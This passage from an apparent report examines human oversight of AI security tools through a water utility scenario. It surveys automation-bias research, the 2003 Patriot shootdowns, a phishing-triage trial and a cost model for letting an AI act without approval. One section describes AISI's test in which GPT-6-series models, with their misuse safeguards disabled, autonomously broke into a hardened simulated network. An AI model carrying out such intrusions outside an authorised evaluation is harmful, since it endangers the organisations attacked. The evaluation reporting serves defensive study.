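
Others see less change. Rapid7, also a vendor, reported in October 2026 that human operators still drove most of the attacks it tracked and that attackers were adopting AI agents more slowly than the technology allowed. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) found that AI had not fundamentally changed practical defence. Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

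The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell, changed its assessment during the autumn. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent but were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Together, these accounts suggest that attacks at machine speed are becoming more common, though they are probably still a minority.

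### The Zero Energy test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network with no human attacker involved. The institute had hardened the network and planted no weaknesses in it. The models started without a login and had to obtain the administrator's scrambled password for the company's research network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

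| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security operations centre, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also describes a mistake in the router's settings that gave the models more access than AISI intended. The models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network also had no real users, cloud services or old equipment, so it differed from most companies'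 networks in ways that could make an attack harder or easier.

Fifteen hours is about 75 times as long as the operator's 12-minute review. If a detector had raised a good alert in the first hour, a person would have had plenty of time to respond. AISI did not test whether anyone would have noticed, so we cannot infer from the result how such a model would fare against a working SOC. The fifteen hours are also a poor guide to the time between an alert and harm, since a detector might not pick up anything until the last few minutes.

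The cost of an attack may matter more to the overseer than its speed. An attacker who could get a model to work without safeguards could try 30 sites on the same night for about $5,000, at the median price per run. This is the case that kept the operator busy until 08:10. Few human attackers have the skill to break into a hardened network, which has limited how many such attacks arrive at once.

Zero Energy contained no pumps or other industrial equipment. AISI has a separate simulation, called Cooling Tower, of an industrial control system. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

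### Gaining time

Gathering evidence takes half of the operator's 12 minutes. A company can shorten the review by having software display the necessary records when the alert arrives. If this cut gathering from 6 minutes to 2, the operator could handle 7.5 alerts an hour, and with 4 alerts arriving an hour, the mean time to finish one would fall from 60 minutes to about 17. But the operator would have to trust the software to choose the right records.

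The company can also make the attack slower or less likely. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports CISA's view that AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. It argues that plants that cannot install a fix within three days should focus on taking equipment off the open internet. If the pump controllers accepted connections only through a separate, guarded machine, an intruder with the engineer's password would have one more barrier to cross, and the tool would have another chance to raise the alert early.

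Some attacks will still be too fast for an operator to approve a response in time. For those, the company must either let the AI act without approval, under conditions that people have set beforehand, or keep the approval step and accept that the operator will sometimes be too late. Companies that keep the approval step are accepting this risk even if they don't state it in their procedures.

### How hurry changes the use of advice

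An operator with a growing queue can also save time by skipping the evidence. This cuts each review from 12 minutes to 6 and clears the queue quickly, but it removes the only step in which the operator can tell real alerts from false ones. It therefore matters whether people follow automated advice more readily under time pressure, and experiments on this have had mixed results.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) asked people to look for prohibited items in X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and some had a less reliable one. Everyone had 9 seconds for some images and 4.5 seconds for others. In the first experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image, and time pressure made decisions worse with or without the aid. In the second, they inspected the image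 before they saw the advice, and time pressure worsened only the decisions of people without an aid.

So the aid protected people from the effects of hurry only when they had looked for themselves first. Earlier research had given reason to hope that hurried people would rely on a good aid and do better. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit, and in most conditions the person and the aid together did worse than the aid alone. For the water company, this suggests showing the operator the session log before the tool's verdict. This is tentative, because glancing at a suitcase is very different from a six-minute investigation that includes a phone call.

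In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were useful. How often a person followed wrong advice was also a key predictor of how they used each kind. A screen that works well for a sceptical operator may therefore work badly for a trusting one, and a company that judges its design by average performance could miss this.

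In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, though with only 28 participants the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Time pressure did seem to make the errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the wrong advice.

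In all three experiments, hurried people still did worse than unhurried people in at least some arrangements, and the order and form of the advice mattered. The results do not support the claim that people in a hurry simply follow the machine. None of the experiments tested security staff working through a queue, where following the tool also shortens the list. That incentive is probably the stronger pressure in a real control room, so the lack of a test seems a serious gap in the evidence.

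### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. Its crews faced an extreme version of the problem of deciding in time, and official inquiries later examined how they made their decisions.

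In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile heading towards their position. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the jet.

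The crew had other problems besides having only a minute to decide. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board judged that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

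This crew was in the loop, and a person chose to fire. But almost everything the crew could check within the minute came from the same system or from the query that had failed. Waiting would have been the best way to get more evidence, but it would have killed them if the computer had been right.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery engages whatever it classifies as a threat unless someone stops it. According to *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), the system reported a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers to the ready state so that the crew could fire if necessary. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, so the commander's order was in effect an order to fire.

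*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. This design made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which a crew would have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With about 60 batteries watching so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The board called for operators to have more involvement and control, and for changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible.

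## Automation bias and what reduces it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. The Patriot crews, for example, had learned to trust a computer that was nearly always right. The bias can make oversight ineffective even when there is plenty of time. A night operator with an hour to review an alert may still approve the tool's proposal without opening the session log.

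### Errors of omission and commission

An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no warning. Suppose an intruder's session at the water company triggers no alert, but a pump starts outside its schedule. An operator who notices the pump and ignores it because there was no alert makes an omission error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. The operator would make one by following the tool's recommendation to isolate the pump controllers at 02:10 when the maintenance schedule on the next screen listed the engineer's repair.

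Psychologists first described the bias in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots of highly automated aircraft. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task and gave some of them a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events when it failed to prompt them. They also followed its wrong advice when that advice contradicted other, fully accurate instruments.

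The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias in people who use AI, including doctors making diagnoses. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result. People may overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

A person can make the same mistake as the tool without showing automation bias. If the engineer's repair was not on any schedule and the engineer's phone was off, isolating the controllers could be a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

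### Complacency, fatigue, distrust and sensible reliance

Several other habits look like automation bias but need different remedies.

| Name | What the person does | At the water company |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the tool instead of checking the evidence | Approves the isolation although the schedule lists a repair |
| Complacency | Monitors too little because the system usually works | Stops looking at the pump screens between alerts |
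| Alert fatigue | Stops taking alerts seriously after too many poor ones | Closes the 02:10 alert unread because the last 30 were false |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejects advice because a machine gave it | Rejects a proposal that would have been convincing from a colleague |
| Justified reliance | Follows the tool where it has proved better and checking would gain little | Accepts the tool's count of failed logins without recounting them |

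Complacency and automation bias overlap. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces both to the way people divide their attention. Complacency tends to appear when someone has other work to do while the automation runs, and it leads to bias if they then make a decision without the information they failed to collect.

Alert fatigue makes people more likely to ignore an AI tool's warnings. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes it to large numbers of alerts, uneven quality and too little context. At the water company, where about 96 of every 100 alerts are false, an operator may well dismiss the tool's warnings yet assume that all is well when it raises none. That operator has alert fatigue and also makes omission errors, so a campaign to make staff "more sceptical of the AI" would address only half of the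 problem. Constant requests for approval can have the opposite effect to alert fatigue, leading people to approve from habit.

Justified reliance is hard to tell apart from automation bias because in both cases the person agrees with the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person who agrees with an AI may have reached the same view without it. Researchers therefore need to know what people would have decided alone. They can ask for a decision before showing the advice, or compare people who have the AI with people who don't.

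In Rosbach and colleagues' *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's. They then changed their verdict to match the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, correcting a mistake in 29 and introducing one in 38.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best evidence about security staff comes from a randomised trial of an AI agent that sorts suspected phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or running malicious software. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

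The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Experts examined them closely and found that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would handle them. He reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and replaced its explanation with one that suited the false verdict. For example, he paired a malicious email posing as a message from Microsoft 365 with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one.

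Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had correctly flagged four as malicious and correctly cleared 19 as harmless. It had apparently flagged one harmless email and cleared one malicious one, and these were the planted errors. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about an AI.
- The "aware" group of 56 saw the five flagged emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
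- The "blind" group of 59 saw the flagged emails first but did not know that an AI had sorted them.

Analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the text of the email, its links and its attachments. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one point for identifying a harmless email. Their pay, up to $85, depended on accuracy and speed.

| Agent's verdict | What Bono measured | Aware group | Control group |
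|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged an attack | Analysts who also called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Analysts who also called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Analysts who called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly cleared an attack | Analysts who called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were much better at recognising harmless emails, but they missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had cleared, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. This happened even though the aware group knew that about one in 20 of the cleared emails would be malicious.

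Analysts treated the agent's "malicious" verdicts differently. Compared with the control group, they were about as likely to spot a wrongly flagged email, and they spent 53% more time on emails that really were malicious. Bono concludes that they used these verdicts to decide which emails to examine more closely and did not accept them automatically.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence on missed attacks. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. With groups of this size, the 6-point difference on wrongly flagged emails has a margin of error of roughly 19 points, so the trial could have failed to detect a considerable bias. The 29-point difference on wrongly cleared attacks is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

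Some of those extra misses may also have come from the order of the emails. The aware group saw the wrongly cleared attack among 20 otherwise harmless emails, after dealing with the flagged ones. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its misses could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono reports misses only for the other two groups.

The phishing task also differs from handling an alert in operational technology (OT). Analysts had everything they needed in one folder and lost a few points for a wrong answer. At the water company, the evidence is in several places, including an engineer's memory, and a false alarm can stop a pump.

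### Whether people should see what the agent clears

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono argues that this is the right design because analysts tend to agree with the agent about cleared emails anyway, so showing them those emails takes time and adds little protection.

His results let us check this with a calculation. Suppose an agent screens 500 emails, 100 of them attacks. It flags 80 of the attacks and 20 harmless emails, and clears the other 20 attacks and 380 harmless emails, the same mix as in the trial. If analysts perform as they did there, those who review only the flagged emails will find 88% of the 80 flagged attacks, or about 70. Those who review everything will also find 54% of the 20 cleared attacks, or about 11 more.

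| Who reviews what | Attacks found | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged emails only, with the agent's verdicts | about 70 | about 11 | about 5 |
| All emails, with the agent's verdicts | about 81 | about 64 | about 17 |
| All emails, without the agent | about 82 | about 143 | about 19 |

The hours are rough estimates. Bono labels his times per email as seconds, but the calculation treats them as minutes because nobody could open and judge 25 emails in under a minute. The figure for flagged emails also uses his estimate that analysts who review only flagged emails find 3.1 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without the agent.

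Closing the cleared emails unread therefore saves about 12 hours and avoids 53 false alarms, but lets 11 more attacks through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack does. An office with other defences against stolen passwords might reasonably choose to save the 12 hours. But analysts who reviewed the cleared emails still caught more than half of the attacks among them, so their review provided more than a little protection.

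In Bono's comparison, analysts without the agent caught 79% of attacks, while analysts who saw only flagged emails caught 70%. The difference was not statistically significant after he adjusted for experience. He takes this to mean that the agent saved time without reducing protection, but the trial was too small to show that. His most striking results, a 6.5-fold rise in attacks found per minute and a 77% improvement in a combined measure of accuracy, also depend on the assumption that the agent makes no mistakes. He writes that the agent's accuracy was closer to 80% in Microsoft's tests on large samples.

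Analysts might do better still if they reviewed the cleared emails without knowing the agent's verdict. If they then performed like the control group, they would catch 83% of the 20 cleared attacks, and the total would rise to about 87, more than in any row of the table. There would also be about 144 false alarms and about 21 hours of work. No group in the trial worked this way, so this is a guess about how people would behave.

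Bono's design does make sense at the water company, where only about one in 100,000 of the sessions the tool lets pass is hostile, compared with one in 20 cleared emails in Bono's trial. Reviewing all 9,948 of those sessions at 12 minutes each would take nearly 2,000 hours a month and find at most one attack every ten months. The company would do better to guard against the tool's misses with a separate alarm, such as one that sounds when a pump changes speed without an order from the control room.

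### When people reject the AI's advice

Security staff do not always favour an algorithm's advice over a person's. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students in computer science eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report described a software flaw and ended with a recommendation to rate the likelihood of attack as medium or high. The researchers attributed some recommendations to a human analyst with over 15 years of experience and others to an established algorithm with high accuracy scores. They also reversed half of the recommendations to contradict the centre's own ratings.

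Labeling a recommendation as coming from an AI rather than a human expert nearly doubled the odds that a student would disagree with it. For example, if 30% of students disagreed with a human expert, about 45% would disagree with the AI. Whether the recommendation was wrong made no statistically significant difference to how often students disagreed. Students with some security experience disagreed less often, but they were no better at picking out the wrong recommendations.

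So the students distrusted the AI without being able to tell when it was wrong. If a company's operators reject a fifth of the tool's proposals, that number alone doesn't show careful oversight, because they may have rejected the wrong ones. Van Gerwen and colleagues call their results preliminary because students lack the pressures and responsibilities of professionals. The students also knew nothing about the algorithm except its name and a line of praise, while an analyst can observe a tool's performance over months.

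Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, studied how trust develops over a series of decisions. Participants worked through alerts in a simulated security operations centre (SOC) with an AI tool that gave good advice on some alerts and misleading advice on others. As the session went on, some participants accepted the tool's advice faster and checked it less. Others grew suspicious after an early error and kept overriding the tool even when it was right. Participants seldom changed either habit once it had formed. They also accepted advice more readily when the tool used confident wording, regardless of the quality of the alert.

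This would matter to a company introducing a new tool, since a bad first week could shape how operators treat it for years. But the evidence is thin. Malamas and Koutras give neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and not all participants were analysts. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how early errors could explain why only some people became suspicious.

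Bono's analysts trusted the agent too much when it gave an all-clear, while the Dutch-report students trusted their algorithm too little. The difference may be due to effort. Accepting an all-clear saved Bono's analysts an investigation, and their pay rewarded speed, whereas a student could disagree with a recommendation without extra work or lost pay. If so, the operator with 30 sites and a growing queue is more like Bono's analysts.

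### Explanations

An AI can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, as Bono showed when he attached borrowed explanations to his planted errors. People may therefore miss bad reasoning even when the AI explains itself, though many designers hope explanations will let them notice it.

In the largest recent test, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions with an AI that explained its answers in different ways. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports the results published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Plain-language explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when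 the AI gave a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis.

Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while others treat it as part of the evidence. A water company's night operator may be both kinds of user. Someone who has run pumps for 20 years can tell that "pump 3 never starts at this hour" is false, but may have no way to judge a claim about unusual network traffic.

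*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it, which helps explain why results vary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. An operator has nothing to check in the explanation "This session is anomalous because its pattern resembles known attacks", but can confirm "The maintenance schedule has no entry for this session" in half a minute if the explanation links to the schedule.

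One experiment compared explanations for security alerts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify 16 simulated alerts each, with four styles of explanation:

| Style | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
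| What would have changed the AI's verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant. Written reasoning was the fastest to use, but beginners sometimes accepted it uncritically. Asking what would have changed the verdict made people think harder but was the most tiring. For instance, an operator at 02:10 might see that the tool would not have raised the alert if the session had come from the engineer's usual laptop, and could then ask about the laptop on the phone call.

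Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and cautions that the study was small. It had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any of these styles is better than no explanation. It also does not report separately how people did when the AI was wrong, which a test of automation bias would need.

### Stated confidence

A tool can also show the operator how far to trust it. The simplest way is to publish its overall accuracy, but that figure doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. Bono's aware group had this figure and still missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared.

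A figure shown beside an alert can also mislead if it ignores the base rate. Displaying the water company tool's 95% catch rate would make an attack seem nearly certain. A more useful label would be "about 1 in 27 alerts like this is a real attack", with a higher proportion during a campaign like that of July 2026.

Confidence ratings for individual cases have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group of physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a confidence rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians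 who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

Qazi and colleagues produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families, rather than taking them from ChatGPT, so the traffic light was in effect a second opinion. The trial therefore supports having other systems check an AI's answer more than it supports asking the AI how sure it is. Because the physicians received the test score and the ratings together, the trial cannot show which helped.

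A tool could instead give no recommendation when its confidence is low. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), with people making a series of personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on every decision and others on only some decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was selective, apparently because they had less advice to weigh against their own judgement. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

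The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With a tool that makes mistakes, the same effect could make confident operators more likely to follow bad advice. The researchers also withheld advice at random, whereas a real tool would withhold it in the hardest cases, when an inexperienced operator most needs help. At the water company, silence could also be dangerous because an operator might take it to mean that the session was harmless. The tool would have to show "unable to judge" as its own kind of alert.

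### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who form their own view first have something to compare the AI's answer with. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI. Even physicians did this, especially when the AI's explanation also came first. Similarly, in Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, looking at the image first protected people with an aid from the effects of time pressure.

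Cognitive forcing designs make people stop and think before accepting advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists cognitive forcing among the methods that have had positive effects in experiments. It probably has the most consistent evidence of any remedy that a company could introduce by changing only the screen. But that evidence comes mostly from short tasks, and people who must commit themselves in writing might become reluctant to accept a correction.

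It is also harder to apply to alerts than to X-rays. A doctor can study a scan without knowing the AI's result, but a night operator opens the session log because the tool has raised an alert, and so already knows what the tool flagged.

The company could still withhold the tool's reasoning and its proposal to isolate the controllers at first. The screen would show only the session log, the maintenance schedule and the state of the pumps until the operator recorded whether the session looked hostile. The company could also mix a few unmarked ordinary sessions into the queue, so that a session's presence there would no longer reveal the tool's verdict. With fewer than two alerts a day, an operator at a single site could spend 12 minutes a day reviewing one extra session. The operator with 30 sites does not have time for this.

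### Evidence from outside the AI

Having operators decide before they see the tool's recommendation helps little if everything on the screen comes from the tool, as almost everything did for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. An operator needs at least one source of evidence that does not share the tool's mistakes.

A second check helps much more when its errors are independent of the tool's. In an average month, the water company's tool raises about 50 false alerts and 1.9 real ones. Suppose the company adds a second check that confirms 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alerts. If the errors are independent, about 2.5 false alerts and 1.8 real ones remain, and an alert that the second check confirms has a 42% chance of being real. If the second check reads the same records and makes the same mistakes as the tool, all 50 false alerts remain and the chance stays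 at about 3.7%.

A second AI model is therefore useful only to the extent that it makes different errors. A second person may not be independent either, if both people consult the same model. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 cybersecurity students who worked without a language model with 10 who could use one. The students with a model did better on most tasks and gave more uniform answers. On one hard question, though, several of them answered wrongly, often matching a defence called redundancy to threats it does little to protect against. With so few students, this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that agreement between two operators who asked the same chatbot may not reflect two independent judgments.

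Calling the engineer is the best independent check at 02:10, because the engineer knows whether they are logged in and has not seen the tool's analysis. The operator should use a phone number from the company's own records, since an intruder could have supplied the one in a maintenance request. A pressure gauge that does not send its readings through the pump controllers would be another good check. Readings from the controllers are less trustworthy, because an intruder with access to the controllers may be able to falsify them.

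The case for independent evidence depends mainly on this kind of reasoning. Qazi and colleagues' traffic light gives it some experimental support, but none of these studies tested whether a phone call or a separate gauge makes infrastructure operators less likely to follow a wrong recommendation. The reasoning is strong enough that a company should not wait for such a test, especially since these checks also work when the operator has no bias.

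### Training and experience

General training in AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. In an earlier trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians to diagnose six invented cases. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those who received advice containing deliberate errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

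The trial does not show that the course was useless, because every physician in it had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a company could not rely on a similar course to protect its operators. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Under the EU AI Act, overseers should be able to remain aware of the bias, which is sensible, but awareness does not always prevent it.

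Experience seems to offer more protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
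|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy may be larger or smaller in other work, since real tools could make different errors from the ones the researchers invented. The Columbia article reports a similar pattern, with medical students deferring to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

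Selection or military training may also reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. On easy items, where people had a good chance of spotting wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison does not show why they followed wrong advice less often.

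Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, recommend training analysts in the automated systems they use and regularly appraising those systems' performance. Their companion review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, adds that a tool should disclose its accuracy record and the options it rejected. Both works draw these proposals from the literature, and neither tested whether they reduce errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, suggests practice in simulations where the AI is deliberately made to give wrong answers.

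That kind of training seems the most promising for the water company, because its operators would learn little about the tool's misses from ordinary work. The tool misses about one hostile session every ten months. An operator who works a quarter of the shifts would be on duty for one roughly every three years, and would probably never learn about it.

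## Which security actions an AI may take alone

A company can let an AI take some actions by itself and require a person's approval for others. The tool at the water company needs approval only to isolate pump controllers. How much authority the tool should have depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would cause, whether staff could undo it, how long they have to decide and how accurate the tool has been.

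### One action at a time

The water company might divide authority like this:

| Action | If it is a mistake | Undoing it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a session's logs | Almost no harm | Nothing to undo | The tool |
| End a remote session and lock the account | An engineer has to stop in the middle of a repair | Minutes | The tool; staff review it later |
| Isolate a pump that fills a storage tank | The control room loses sight of the pump | Minutes, or hours if someone must drive there | The tool, within set limits |
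| Isolate a pump that supplies a hospital | The hospital may lose pressure | Reconnecting the pump does not undo the harm | The operator |
| Reload a controller's program | The pump may run wrongly, and traces of the intruder disappear | Only from a saved copy | An engineer |

The hospital's pump is the hardest case because isolating it needlessly could do great harm, but so could giving an intruder 12 more minutes while the operator investigates. Requiring human approval for every important action would guard only against needless isolation.

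The company also needs to know how often the tool is right about each action, and a record built on familiar attacks can mislead. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's network and defended it with a system that combined detection rules with Google's Gemini 4 model. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned the rules for, but only 17% of other attacks. The AI's stated confidence can't replace a track record. Two small models that Canale trained for the same job reported 90% confidence in every answer.

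### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

The choice between acting at once and waiting for a person is a problem in expected costs. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a general method for such choices, which requires the error rates of both the person and the machine, the costs of their mistakes and the chance that something is wrong in the first place. A simple version for the water company uses six quantities:

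| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the alert is real | 0.037 |
| H | Harm of an attack that nobody stops | €2 million |
| C | Cost of isolating the controllers needlessly | varies by pump |
| q | Chance that the harm comes before the operator decides | 0.3 |
| m | Chance that the operator dismisses a real attack | 0.1 |
| a | Chance that the operator confirms a false alarm | 0.2 |

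Assume that isolating the controllers at once stops any attack. The company then loses money only if the alert was false, so the expected cost per alert is

(1 − p)C

If the tool waits for review, a real attack can still succeed in two ways. The harm may come before the operator decides, which has a chance of q. If there is still time, the operator may dismiss the alert, which adds a chance of (1 − q)m. The operator may also confirm a false alarm, at a cost of C. Waiting therefore costs

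p[q + (1 − q)m]H + (1 − p)aC

In the example the square brackets come to 0.37, so real attacks account for 0.037 × 0.37 × €2 million, or about €27,400 per alert, whatever an isolation costs. The totals are:

| Cost of a needless isolation | Acting at once | Waiting for review |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €19,300 | €31,200 |
| €35,500 | €34,200 | €34,200 |
| €200,000 | €192,600 | €65,900 |

The tool should isolate the €20,000 pump by itself and ask about the €200,000 pump, although the alert is the same. The costs are equal when

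C = p/(1 − p) × [q + (1 − q)m]/(1 − a) × H ≈ €35,500

This threshold rises with the chance of a real attack. During a campaign that raised that chance to 28%, the threshold would be roughly €350,000, and the tool should then isolate even the €200,000 pump without human approval. A company could therefore prepare two sets of permissions and switch between them when the authorities warn of a campaign.

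Reviewing an alert can also be worse than ignoring it. Ignoring every alert costs an average of p × H, or €74,000, per alert. If a needless isolation costs more than about €242,000, an operator who confirms a fifth of false alarms costs the company more than one who never isolates anything. The company would then need a better review, perhaps with a second source of evidence, before it let anyone isolate that pump.

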